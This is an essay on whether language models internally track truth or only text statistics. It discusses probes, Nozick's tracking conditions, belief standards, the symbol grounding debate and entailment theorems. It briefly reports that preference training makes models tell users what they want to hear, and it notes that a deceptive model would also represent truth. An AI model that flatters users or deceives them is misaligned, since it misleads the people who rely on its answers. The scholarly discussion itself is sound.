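# Internal representations of truth in AI systems, compared with next-token prediction

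## What it would mean for an AI system to track truth

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers begin by training a model to continue existing documents, which contain errors, lies, jokes and fiction alongside accurate statements. Researchers therefore ask whether the finished model has internal states that track what is true, or only states that help predict what people tend to write. If some internal state does track truth, an engineer could read it directly and detect when the model gives an answer that this state marks as false.

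A statement's likelihood as text, its consistency and its truth are easy to confuse. Most of the terms below are meant to distinguish them.

### How developers train a language model

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example "New Orleans is in". A good model puts high probability on "Louisiana" next and very little on "banana". In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the developers' software feeds the model a passage, looks at the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's parameters (written θ) to raise it. For a text of T tokens x₁, …, x_T, training lowers the average penalty

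L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ) is the probability the model gave to the actual token after seeing the ones before it. With natural logarithms, a model that gave "Louisiana" a probability of 0.9 pays a penalty of about 0.1, and one that gave it 0.01 pays 4.6.

This formula has no term for truth. If a document contains "New Orleans is in Texas", a model that expected "Louisiana" is penalized. A text predictor could still track truth, because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, we can't infer how a system reaches its training goal from the goal alone. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, and people still track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them survive and reproduce.

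Training also now involves more than text prediction. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the process in unusual detail for a family of fully open models. The largest, with 375 billion parameters, learned to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, and then on another 1.9 trillion that were chosen more carefully. Even this stage did not rely only on existing text, since the team's own pipelines generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pre-training text. In post-training, the team trained separate versions of the model for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following (including when to abstain). In each domain, the model acted in an environment such as a search engine or a sandbox for running code, a verifier scored the outcome, and the update reinforced whatever had succeeded. The team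 then merged the versions and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on demonstrations.

The middle step, reinforcement learning, has a different objective. *Controllable AI* (2026) writes it as

maximize over θ: E[R(x)], with x drawn from p(x; θ)

which is the average reward R over texts that the model itself produces. What this does for truth depends on R. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, R stands for what human raters prefer, and Herrmann and Levinstein describe the result as models that get better at telling users what they want to hear. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance by running a test on the code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as the method for tasks that require factual correctness, such as mathematics and code generation. The developers of Mellum 2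 explain in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) that they chose it because every prompt in their training set had an unambiguous automatic check, so they never had to train a second model to imitate human judgment and then live with its errors. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers working on reasoning and agents often skip preference tuning entirely.

Developers of the leading closed models give fewer details but describe the same broad sequence. Anthropic says it pre-trained Claude Fable 5.1 on web, private and synthetic data, then post-trained it into an assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits a combination of pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work.

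So current models are trained directly to be correct, at least where a program can check the answer. No such program exists for most claims about history, medicine or politics, so training on those claims relies on text and raters' preferences. Pre-training still uses most of the compute in the K2-Horizon recipe. *What Broke & Why* notes that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. Evidence about a model that has only been pre-trained may not apply to an assistant, or vice versa.

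### Layers, activations and probes

To get from input text to output probabilities, the network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each list separately. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. The largest K2-Horizon model has 61 layers and 6,144 numbers per token position, so a ten-token sentence produces about 3.7 million activations, counting one list per layer. Unlike with a human brain, a researcher can record every activation, and can also change any of them mid-computation to see how the output changes.

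To find out whether the activations contain information about some property of the input, researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier that takes the activations as input rather than the text. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum, w·h + b, where h is the list of activations and w and b are numbers fitted on labeled examples. If the sum is positive for true statements and negative for false ones, then w defines a truth direction in the space of activations. A successful probe shows that its label can be recovered from the activations, but it doesn't establish whether the property it detects is truth or whether the model uses it.

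### Consistency is not truth

A proposition is what a declarative sentence states, and its truth value is true or false. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" state the same proposition when viewed from the same side, so they have the same truth value. Replacing one with the other is an equivalent rewording, a logical transformation that preserves truth value. Negation is a logical transformation that reverses it, so if "Paris is in France" is true, "Paris is not in France" is false. Both transformations are useful to experimenters, who know how each affects truth value even without knowing whether the original sentence is true.

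Logicians study these relations with formulas whose letters stand for propositions. Take

(a or b) and (not a or b) and (not b or c)

A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its letters makes the whole formula true. This one is satisfiable because all three brackets hold when b and c are true, whatever a is. These are the only values of b and c that work. If b were false, a would have to be true for the first bracket to hold and false for the second. So b must be true, and then c must be true for the third bracket to hold.

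Adding a fourth condition, "not c", makes the formula unsatisfiable, because no assignment meets all four conditions. This is equivalent to the original formula entailing c, since one statement entails another exactly when the first cannot be true while the second is false. Any three of the four conditions can hold together, so a system could pass every check on pairs of these statements and still be inconsistent.

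Statements in ordinary language are consistent when they can all be true together. (For probabilities the matching word is coherent: the probabilities given to a statement and its negation must sum to 1, for example.) Inconsistency proves that something is false. Consistency proves much less. Consider these sentences:

- People use only ten percent of their brains.
- The other ninety percent lies idle.
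- An injury to the idle part does no harm.

Statements can be consistent with one another and still all be false, and a false statement can be very common. A model that reads "people use only ten percent of their" and predicts "brains" has predicted the text well, but it would be wrong to mark the resulting statement as true.

### What tracking adds to being right

In Bertrand Russell's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, someone glances at a stopped clock when it happens to show the correct time. They form a true belief about the time, but they don't have knowledge, because the belief has no connection to the actual time.

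The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed an account of that connection in 1981, abridged in Nozick's *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988). On this account a person S knows a proposition p when four conditions hold:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, S would believe that p.

Nozick says that a true belief tracks the truth when it meets the third and fourth conditions. The clock-watcher's belief fails the third, because it would have been the same had it been ten minutes later. The fourth adds a further requirement, even though p is already true and S already believes it, because it covers situations slightly different from the actual one. Nozick borrows a case in which newspapers correctly report a dictator's death and then all falsely deny it. One man misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. He would have dropped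 the belief if he had seen them, as everyone else did, so he does not track the truth. Both conditions cover only situations close to the actual one. *The distinction applied to knowledge* (Alston, 1998) sets out a fuller version, which also holds fixed the method by which the person forms the belief.

An AI system meets the third condition if, in nearby situations where the statement is false, the system would not hold it true. The method here is most naturally a particular model with its prompt and tools. Suppose a model holds that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If Australia had chosen Melbourne, encyclopedias would have named Melbourne, and a model trained on them would very probably hold that instead. But suppose a flattering anecdote about a celebrity is true, and people would repeat it just as often if it were false. A model that learned the anecdote from this repetition is right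 about it but does not track its truth, because the model would have learned it either way.

If Australia moved its capital next week, a model with fixed parameters and no access to news would still name Canberra. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) builds its account on a distinction between derivative and live answerability. A model has derivative answerability when it inherits the effects of corrections that people made before its training. Live answerability requires a current route by which a new discrepancy can affect the output, as when a model writes a program, runs it and revises the code after a failed test. Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick does, to mean patterned support for getting things right, and leaves aside the dispute over whether a model's states mean anything in the first place.

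Nozick's third condition is hard to test because it concerns the same statement under different facts. An experimenter who compares a model's activations for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy" is changing the statement while the facts stay the same, and a difference in activations might come from how often the words in each sentence occur together. To get closer to Nozick's condition, the experimenter has to control the facts, for instance by training a small model on an invented world and changing what is true in it.

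The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that most epistemologists now reject the third condition of Nozick's account as a requirement for knowledge. The chief reason is its strange implication that an ordinary person can know that she has hands but cannot know that she is not a handless victim of a deceiving demon, since she would believe she wasn't one even if she were. Barrington's *Where Tracking Loses Traction* adds thirteen counterexamples to Nozick's theory. Some philosophers prefer a condition called safety, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as the requirement that the belief could not easily have been false.

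A thermometer is useful because its reading would differ if the temperature did, and wanting that from it doesn't require a theory of knowledge. Much of the debate about knowledge can therefore be set aside here, but one objection does bear on AI systems. Wolff (1998), in *Philosophical Explanations*, notes that on Nozick's account a person can know "p and q" without knowing q. Imagine a system that reads a museum's website and concludes that the museum is open today and that its Vermeer is genuine. If that combined statement were false, the most likely reason is that the museum is closed, and the website would show it. But if the Vermeer were an undetected forgery, the website would read the same. The system therefore tracks the combined statement but not the claim that the Vermeer is genuine. Because valid inference from a tracked statement can lead to an untracked one, checking a system's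 logic cannot replace checking whether its conclusions track the facts.

### Four standards for calling an internal state a belief

Nozick could take it for granted that people have beliefs, but researchers studying a language model first have to find something in it that functions as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for an internal state to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

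**Accuracy** means that the state should mostly be right on questions where the model ought to have the answer. Testing this requires settled facts, and on settled facts many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein cite probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained in 2023 on statements like "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". The training data contained no negations. Adding sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts lowered the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about chance, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had therefore found something other than truth. Accuracy also distinguishes truth from other things a network might represent. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applied the same four standards to emotion representations,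 but accuracy had no counterpart there because there is no outside fact for an emotion to match.

**Coherence** requires the state to respect logic and stay the same when a sentence is reworded. The number of stars in the Milky Way is either odd or even, so the probabilities read from the model for those two statements should sum to 1, even though nobody knows which is true. Coherence can therefore be tested without an answer key. It is too weak by itself, because other properties, such as "most Westerners believe this", can come close to passing the same tests. Herrmann and Levinstein also ask that the state work across logical combinations of sentences. Negation tests alone would pass a state that labels every truth false and every falsehood true. That state fails on "and", because if q is true and r is false, it labels "q and r" true while labeling q false.

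**Uniformity** means that the same way of reading the state should work across subjects. A probe that works on the relative size of numbers but fails on the locations of cities does not meet this standard. Uniformity would be useful because researchers could fit a probe on questions they can answer, then apply it to ones they can't. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the standard is partly about convenience. A model might track truth in a piecemeal way that current methods cannot follow, and better methods could change what counts as uniform.

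**Use** means that the model should rely on the state, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to write. In their thought experiment, a prompt says that it is raining and offers an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. The researcher then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward the false side of the truth direction. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state as a belief. Such tests are harder to interpret when the model's goal is unknown. A deceptive system needs to represent the truth as much as an honest one does, and the same intervention would change their answers in different ways.

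## Whether internal states can be about the world

In their four standards, Herrmann and Levinstein assume that a state inside a language model can be about something, such as umbrellas. Some philosophers and linguists deny this of any system that learned only from text. If they are right, a probe might still sort true sentences from false ones very well, but nothing inside the model would itself be true or false of the world, because any connection to the world would come from the people reading the results.

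### The dictionary and the octopus

The AI programs of the 1980s manipulated symbols such as DOG according to rules. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how such a symbol could have a meaning of its own, rather than one "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the program's position to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone. A learner who looks up one unknown character finds several more, looks those up too, and eventually arrives back at the first without having connected any of them to a horse or a river.

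Applied to language models, the argument has three premises:

1. A symbol has a meaning of its own only if something besides an interpreter connects it to the things it is about.
2. Links from symbols to other symbols never add up to such a connection.
3. A system that learned only from text has nothing except links between symbols.

It follows that the states of such a system mean nothing apart from what people read into them.

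Modern networks compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether this helps connect a network's internal states to the world. Training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so a vector is less arbitrary than the letters D-O-G. But similarity is still only a relation between vectors, so the learner is on what they call "a carousel of numbers", moving from one vector to another without reaching anything in the world.

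Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the argument its best-known modern form in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers stranded on neighboring islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering both castaways. Its messages about coconuts read well, but it has never connected the signal "coconut" with any coconut, so intuitively the messages mean nothing until a castaway interprets them.

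Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked, for example, how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now often answer such questions plausibly, and Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. Their version of the argument is harder to dismiss, and no test of a model's answers could refute it, because it no longer predicts any wrong answers.

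Bender and Koller also think meaning requires more than reference. In a passage quoted in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, they define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. An octopus that doesn't know it is talking to anyone has no such intention, so it doesn't meet this definition. But something without intentions can still be true or false, as when a map is wrong about a coastline.

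### What would make a state refer

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that links between symbols are not enough. They deny that a text-trained model has nothing else. Their case begins by separating five things that researchers call grounding, which differ in what they connect to a system's representation of "dog":

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the representation to |
|---|---|
| Referential | actual dogs |
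| Sensorimotor | stored sights, sounds and movements involving dogs |
| Relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | the way a conversation partner uses the word |
| Epistemic | entries about dogs in a knowledge base |

Only referential grounding connects the word "dog" to actual dogs. A stored picture of a dog or a database entry needs that connection just as much. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the relevant notion but holds that the grounding problem remains unsolved.

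This counts against Harnad's original solution, at least as Coelho Mollo and Millière read it. Harnad proposed to ground a basic vocabulary in sensory input and build the rest of the language by combining those words. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), the input would take the form of analog copies of the patterns on the sense organs, reduced to the features that identify a category. Harnad replied in a blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023), written after only skimming Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, that he had meant actual referents all along. On his account, a word is directly grounded when the speaker can recognize and manipulate the thing it names. Both sides therefore want grounding to connect words to their referents, but they disagree about what produces that connection.

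Coelho Mollo and Millière base their own answer on theories that philosophers developed for brains. In these theories, a state must carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must use the state for that information. Neither condition is enough, because every effect carries information about its cause, and smoke cannot misrepresent fire. A representation can be wrong, so the theory also needs a standard for when a state has failed.

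Biology suggests that the standard could come from function. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because doing so kept past animals alive long enough to reproduce. A heart that stops is therefore failing to perform its function. Likewise, certain neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution favored animals whose neurons did so. In the Kanizsa illusion, people see the sides of a triangle that nobody drew. Their edge-detecting neurons are active when no edge is present, so by this standard the neurons misrepresent the page.

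A state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and evolution or learning kept the state because it carried that information. These conditions don't require much accuracy, so a model that often makes things up can still have states that refer, though some of them will be false. Reference determines only whether a state can be true or false, and tracking the truth in Nozick's sense requires more.

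### Whether text can supply the connection

Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it and be wrong about it, because they learned the word from other people, some of whom had handled it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model is connected to the world in a similar way. It learns from text written by people who perceive and act in the world, and the world shapes what they write.

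Harnad grants that most words get their meaning through other words. In *Vector Grounding?* he cites his own group's work on dictionaries, which found that someone who already had about 1,000 grounded words could learn all the others from definitions. But those 1,000 must get their meaning some other way. A blind person can learn a great deal about color from sighted people because she can relate what they say to her own experience. A reader learning about uranium already understands words like "metal" and "heavy", but on Harnad's view a text-trained model has no grounded words to start from. After the final publication of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a model's complete dependence on people's contact with the world is a substantial difference from the biological case.

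How much the difference matters depends on what grounding is meant to provide. Harnad wants words to mean something to the speaker, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière want states to have conditions under which they are correct, and explicitly leave out understanding and consciousness. Their notion seems more relevant to whether a state is true.

The harder part of their case is showing that training keeps states because of the information they carry about the world. Their main argument concerns post-training. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and mark the more truthful one in each. A method called direct preference optimization then raises the probability of the preferred answers and lowers that of the rejected ones. States that help the model give true answers persist because they carry the relevant information, so they acquire the function of carrying it.

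This example overestimates the judges, who can only mark answers by what they believe to be true. When they share a mistake, training favors states that follow the mistake, and one could argue on the same theory that the state's function is to carry information about the judges' opinions. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks is a better example, because whether code passes a test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it.

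The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, whom Coelho Mollo and Millière quote, has a different objection. He finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" such as fine-tuning should make the difference between meaning and no meaning, when pre-training is what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is irrelevant, since many simple organisms have states that refer, and this seems right.

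More tentatively, they argue that pre-training alone can sometimes produce internal states that are about the world. People can describe a single situation in many ways, so a network with limited capacity may predict text better by representing the situation than by memorizing descriptions. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello and developed internal states that track the position on the board. They expect this only in limited domains, because most text lacks a game's fixed set of pieces and strict rules.

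If Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory is right, activations alone cannot show whether a model's internal state refers to anything, and a researcher would also need the training history. Suppose an untrained network happened to start with exactly the same parameters as a trained one. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the untrained network's states would refer to nothing, because no training selected them. But the two networks would compute identical activations for every input, and a probe would work equally well on both. An engineer who only wants to catch false answers could use the probe on either network.

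### Cameras and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, so letting the octopus see the world would not be enough to make its words refer to things in it. Images and bodies are unnecessary if post-training on text can establish reference. The paper describes two systems to show that they are also insufficient.

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that learned to match pictures with their captions. It was trained only on whether each match was correct, so the authors doubt that its states refer to anything in the scenes. SayCan connects a language model to a robot. The model breaks an instruction, such as fetching a drink, into simple steps, and a separate controller carries them out. The language model was not trained on whether the robot succeeded, so connecting it to the robot does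 not change what its states are about.

The verdict on CLIP is in tension with the argument from pre-training. If representing a situation helps a network predict sentences about it, then representing a dog should help a network match dog pictures with dog captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière see no obvious pressure in CLIP's training to form such representations, but they don't explain why text prediction would create so much more.

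Coelho Mollo and Millière are more optimistic about robots that learn from acting. They note that training in Google's Gemini Robotics models and Physical Intelligence's π series ties perception to action, and that it preserves some internal states because those states help the robot achieve the intended result.

In John Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) reports Searle's reply that adding cameras and microphones would not help the man understand, because they deliver "just more Chinese". Their signals reach him as more marks to look up.

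Harnad accepts Searle's argument for chatbots but not for robots. Searle argues that a person could execute a Chinese chat program by hand without understanding Chinese, so executing the program can't be enough to produce understanding. In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) points out that nobody can become a robot by executing its program, because seeing and grasping are more than computation. He responds in *Vector Grounding?* to the claim that cameras and bodies are unnecessary, saying it's unclear how many senses, or what sort of body, direct grounding requires. His test is whether the system can recognize and manipulate what its basic words name. A language model that was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it", but a chatbot that accepts photographs still couldn't manipulate anything.

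Harnad and his critics therefore nearly agree about a robot that learns from its own successes and failures, though they still disagree sharply about chatbots.

### Models of text, and borrowed meaning

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, accept all three premises and make the stronger claim that language models track patterns of co-occurrence and continuation in text, not truth conditions (the circumstances under which a sentence would be true). They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph of tokens, in which the model samples each token without regard to whether the continuation is true. On this account, ungrounded output is normal, and an answer is accurate when the probabilities happen to match the facts or when some external mechanism constrains them. Image input doesn't help much, in their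 view, because the model receives encoded images and does not explore the world with a body. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* similarly treats text-only models as completely ungrounded, but credits current multimodal models with shallow understanding.

Describing sampling as a walk on a graph of words is accurate, but it doesn't establish that models track only text. A weather station that printed its forecasts one word at a time, choosing each word at random from a distribution, would fit the same description even if its distribution came from excellent measurements. To find out whether a model computes its probabilities from anything that follows the facts, researchers have to examine the computation. The claim that models track only text is therefore partly empirical, and experiments on activations can count against it.

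Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, also deny that models have solved the grounding problem, but explain why the models are useful anyway. Models circumvent the problem by exploiting content that people have already grounded. The paper compares two routes to an answer. A person in some situation h (with certain background knowledge and a question) can consult reliable sources and interpret them, or can prompt a model and interpret its output. Let P_human(h) be the set of propositions that an ideally careful person could draw from the sources, and P_AI(h) the set that the person draws from the model's output. The model's answer is free of hallucination when

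P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

that is, when everything in it was also available from the sources. Truth is a separate matter. The paper treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it holds, and the proposition is true when the actual world belongs to that set.

Until the mid-1950s, textbooks gave the number of human chromosomes as 48, but the correct number is 46. By this definition, if a language model had been trained on a library from 1950, the answer "48" would be false but not a hallucination, while "46" would be true but a hallucination. People could correct the error by looking at cells again. In the paper's diagrams, an arrow for experience runs from people directly to the world, and the model's route has no such arrow.

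Harnad largely agrees. *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, his comment on the paper, describes language models as "cheating" with a huge amount of text from people whose words are grounded. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept nearly every fact in this account, but they would add that dependence on other people explains how a state came to refer to uranium and does not show that it fails to refer. On either view, a model that learns only from text inherits the mistakes its sources share.

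### Meaning without reference

Another response is to deny that meaning requires a connection to things. The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that a sentence's meaning depends on its role in reasoning, including what follows from it and what would count against it, under norms that speakers hold each other to. For example, someone who grasps "larger" can infer from "A is larger than B" that B is not larger than A. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply this view to language models. If meaning is inferential role, the octopus could grasp the meaning of "coconut" without any connection to coconuts.

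One of their arguments is weak. They reject the theory that a sentence's meaning consists in its truth conditions because it would make a model's output meaningless, which they find counterintuitive, but anyone persuaded by the octopus argument finds that conclusion intuitive. They also admit to tensions in applying Brandom's theory, which concerns people giving and asking for reasons, to a network that processes numbers.

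This approach has a more serious drawback when applied to truth. Arai and Tsugawa regard truth in language models as relative to the training data, and propose a consensus theory of truth suited to models, drawing on the human feedback used in post-training. If consensus is truth, "humans have 48 chromosomes" was true in 1950, when biologists generally accepted that number. An engineer therefore cannot use this notion of truth to detect widely shared errors, even if it describes well how the model handles words.

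A few words seem to get their meaning from inferential role alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière make an exception for logical connectives such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow, and they cite evidence that models can learn some entailment relations from co-occurrence statistics. Harnad makes nearly the same exception. One can point to a cat but not to an "if", so the grounding problem applies only to words with referents, which make up at least 95% of the vocabulary.

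### What logic can do without grounding

Logic-based systems rely heavily on that exception. A satisfiability solver is a program that takes a formula and either finds values that make it true or establishes that there are none. Take the earlier formula:

(a or b) and (not a or b) and (not b or c)

Given a formula with variables a, b and c, a solver can correctly report that the formula is satisfiable and that b and c must both be true, even if the variables stand for nothing. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that the grounding problem affects formal logic as much as ordinary words. The problem does no harm here because the solver's answer concerns only the formula.

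Let a be "it is raining in Paris", b "Paris is in France" and c "Paris is in Europe". The formula is then true whether or not it is raining. If a and c stay the same but b becomes "Paris is in Italy", the formula is false whatever the weather, because it is true only if b is true. The solver's input and output are identical in both cases. Its calculation can't show which interpretation matches the world, because the interpretation isn't part of the calculation.

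Even a solver's verdict on consistency can be wrong when the letters stand for ordinary statements. Let b be "the cup is to the right of the dog" and c "the dog is to the right of the cup", seen from the same side. They cannot both be true, but the solver still assigns true to both. It correctly reports that no assignment works only after someone adds the condition (not b or not c). A result of "unsatisfiable" is safer because it holds whatever the letters mean, while "satisfiable" guarantees only that the conditions someone wrote down do not conflict.

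### Where a system can get its grounding

Anyone who proposes a truth-tracking system has to explain what connects its variables to the world. That connection can come from a designer's labels, text that people wrote, or measurements such as sensor readings.

With labels, a person decides that b stands for "Paris is in France". MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed blood infections, worked this way, matching a patient's symptoms against its medical rules. Labels are precise and easy to inspect, but their connection to the world exists only in the designer's head and documentation. If a clerk enters a temperature in Fahrenheit where the rules expect Celsius, the diagnosis can be wrong even if every inference is valid. Translating ordinary sentences into variables can fail in the same way if one variable is used for two different claims, or two variables for the same claim.

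Human text covers far more subjects than any designer could label. It also mixes observation with rumor, fiction and copying, and many pages that repeat one source can look like independent sources. A designer might try to separate the fact that somebody made a claim from the claim itself, but the system would still have to work out which claims are true, and comparing sources won't expose a mistake they all share.

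Sensors respond to the world whatever people believe about it, so they are a natural way to correct shared mistakes, but they may not measure what the designer intended. A thermometer fixed to a sunlit wall can read 31 degrees when the air is at 24. A model trained to predict its readings does best by representing the wall's temperature, and more readings from the same thermometer will only make it better at that. Someone also has to label the readings as air temperature or something else, and a wrong label can spoil good measurements. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a model's states track features of the world that match no human concept. Such a state could be accurate without corresponding to any sentence a person could check.

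## What predicting text can teach about truth, in theory

People usually write to tell someone something, so what they write depends partly on what their sentences mean. A system that predicted their writing perfectly would have to reproduce the effects of meaning. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) formalized this idea in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. They proved that if writers follow certain rules, a researcher could use the probabilities of their texts to work out which sentences entail which others, without knowing what any sentence means. The theorem is a reply to Bender and Koller, who used a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that nothing can learn meaning from text alone.

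### Entailment from probabilities

The proof simplifies writers by assuming that each has a complete set of beliefs about the world, called w. Each sentence is true in some possible worlds and false in others. "John has at least two cats" is true in the worlds where he has two or three cats and false where he has one or none. The model receives only texts by many writers with different beliefs and never observes w, which is a latent variable.

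Merrill and colleagues begin with writers who choose at random, with equal probability, among all the sentences they believe. Suppose John has between zero and three cats, and a quarter of writers believe each number. At each step a writer can say "at least one cat" or "at least two cats", if they believe it, or can stop. Someone who believes in two or three cats has three options, so any particular pair of sentences has a probability of 1/9. Someone who believes in one cat has only two options, and says "at least one" twice with a probability of 1/4. The averages over all writers are:

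| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least two. At least one. | 0.056 |
| At least two. At least two. | 0.056 |
| At least one. At least two. | 0.056 |
| At least one. At least one. | 0.118 |

After "at least two", a writer is exactly as likely to continue with "at least one" as to repeat the sentence. For these writers, the two probabilities are equal only when the first sentence entails the continuation. After "at least one", a writer is about twice as likely to repeat the sentence as to continue with "at least two", because writers who believe there is only one cat can repeat the sentence but can't claim there are two.

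Real people don't pick true sentences at random. The main theorem therefore uses a model based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers try to be informative without wasting words. The probability that a writer with beliefs w produces a text z is proportional to

exp(α · I(z; w) − c(z))

where I is how much the text tells a reader about those beliefs, c is the cost of producing it (its length, for example), and α is the weight the writer gives to being informative. A reader learns nothing from a sentence that the earlier text already entails, so these writers seldom add one. They wouldn't write "I have two cats. I have a cat."

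For such writers, the test for whether x entails y combines four probabilities, with $ marking the end of a text:

score(x, y) = [log p(xy) − log p(x$)] − [log p(yy) − log p(y$)]

The left bracket compares adding y after x with stopping after x. Stopping conveys nothing, and neither does y if x entails it, so in that case the two options differ only in cost. The right bracket makes the same comparison after y itself. Repeating y conveys nothing, so this bracket measures the same difference in cost. If a redundant y is a thousand times less likely than stopping, both brackets equal about −6.9 and the score is zero. If x doesn't entail y, then y gives the reader new information in some worlds and is false in others, so the left bracket depends on more than cost and the score should move away from zero.

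The original proof concluded that a zero score was equivalent to entailment, but *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports, as a correction, that the score can also be zero when y nearly contradicts x.

Pre-training pushes a model's probabilities toward those of real text, and a perfect predictor would get all four probabilities right. The theorem is therefore about a model's outputs, from which an outsider can calculate entailments. It doesn't prove that the model represents these entailments internally, or that it would use them when answering a question.

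No real model predicts text perfectly, which matters for testing entailment. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the amount of text used to train GPT-3. Each additional word multiplies the requirement by 21, so ten-word sentences would need about 10¹⁷. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the test depends on p(yy), the probability that someone says the same thing twice in a row. Such repetition is so rare that a model could estimate its probability badly with little effect on its training loss. However, in an artificial language with three possible worlds and seven utterances, the test separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better than chance.

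Merrill and colleagues also prove, more generally, that entailment can be recovered from text probabilities for any kind of writer, provided that any difference in which sentences entail which changes the probability of some text. But the proof does not give a formula for recovering it, and it might be impossible for any computer to carry out the calculation.

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Yoav Goldberg, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith had already found a case like that. They studied assertions in computer code, such as a line stating that two expressions have the same value. Their proof assumes that programmers write true assertions more often than false ones. A system can then learn from assertions which expressions are equivalent, provided every expression keeps its value wherever it appears. If an expression's value can depend on its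 context, as a variable's does, the problem can become uncomputable. Ordinary language has many such expressions, including "here" and "she", although it also contains clues that the paper's formal model leaves out.

Even where the entailment test works, it shows only whether one sentence entails another, not whether either is true. The worlds in the proof are what writers believe, and the formula doesn't include the actual world. If every writer believed that humans have 48 chromosomes, the test could correctly establish that having 48 entails having more than 40. All four probabilities would be the same whatever the real number was, so the test can't satisfy Nozick's condition that a belief would change if the facts did.

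### Real writers repeat themselves

In the 2024 follow-up, Merrill and colleagues tried the test on twelve language models with 117 million to 70 billion parameters. They used four broad collections of sentence pairs labeled for entailment, plus smaller sets that each isolated one feature of grammar or logic. On the broad collections, the score predicted entailment better than chance, but in the wrong direction. In theory, entailed pairs should score near zero and other pairs higher. Instead, the entailed pairs tended to score higher.

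The reversal remained when the researchers left out contradictory pairs, which should score low because people rarely write contradictions. Contradictions therefore can't fully explain it. The reversal was also stronger in models that were better at predicting text, which suggests it isn't noise. The original direction held for "and" and "or" ("I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia" but not "I saw James and Olivia"), and mostly for numbers.

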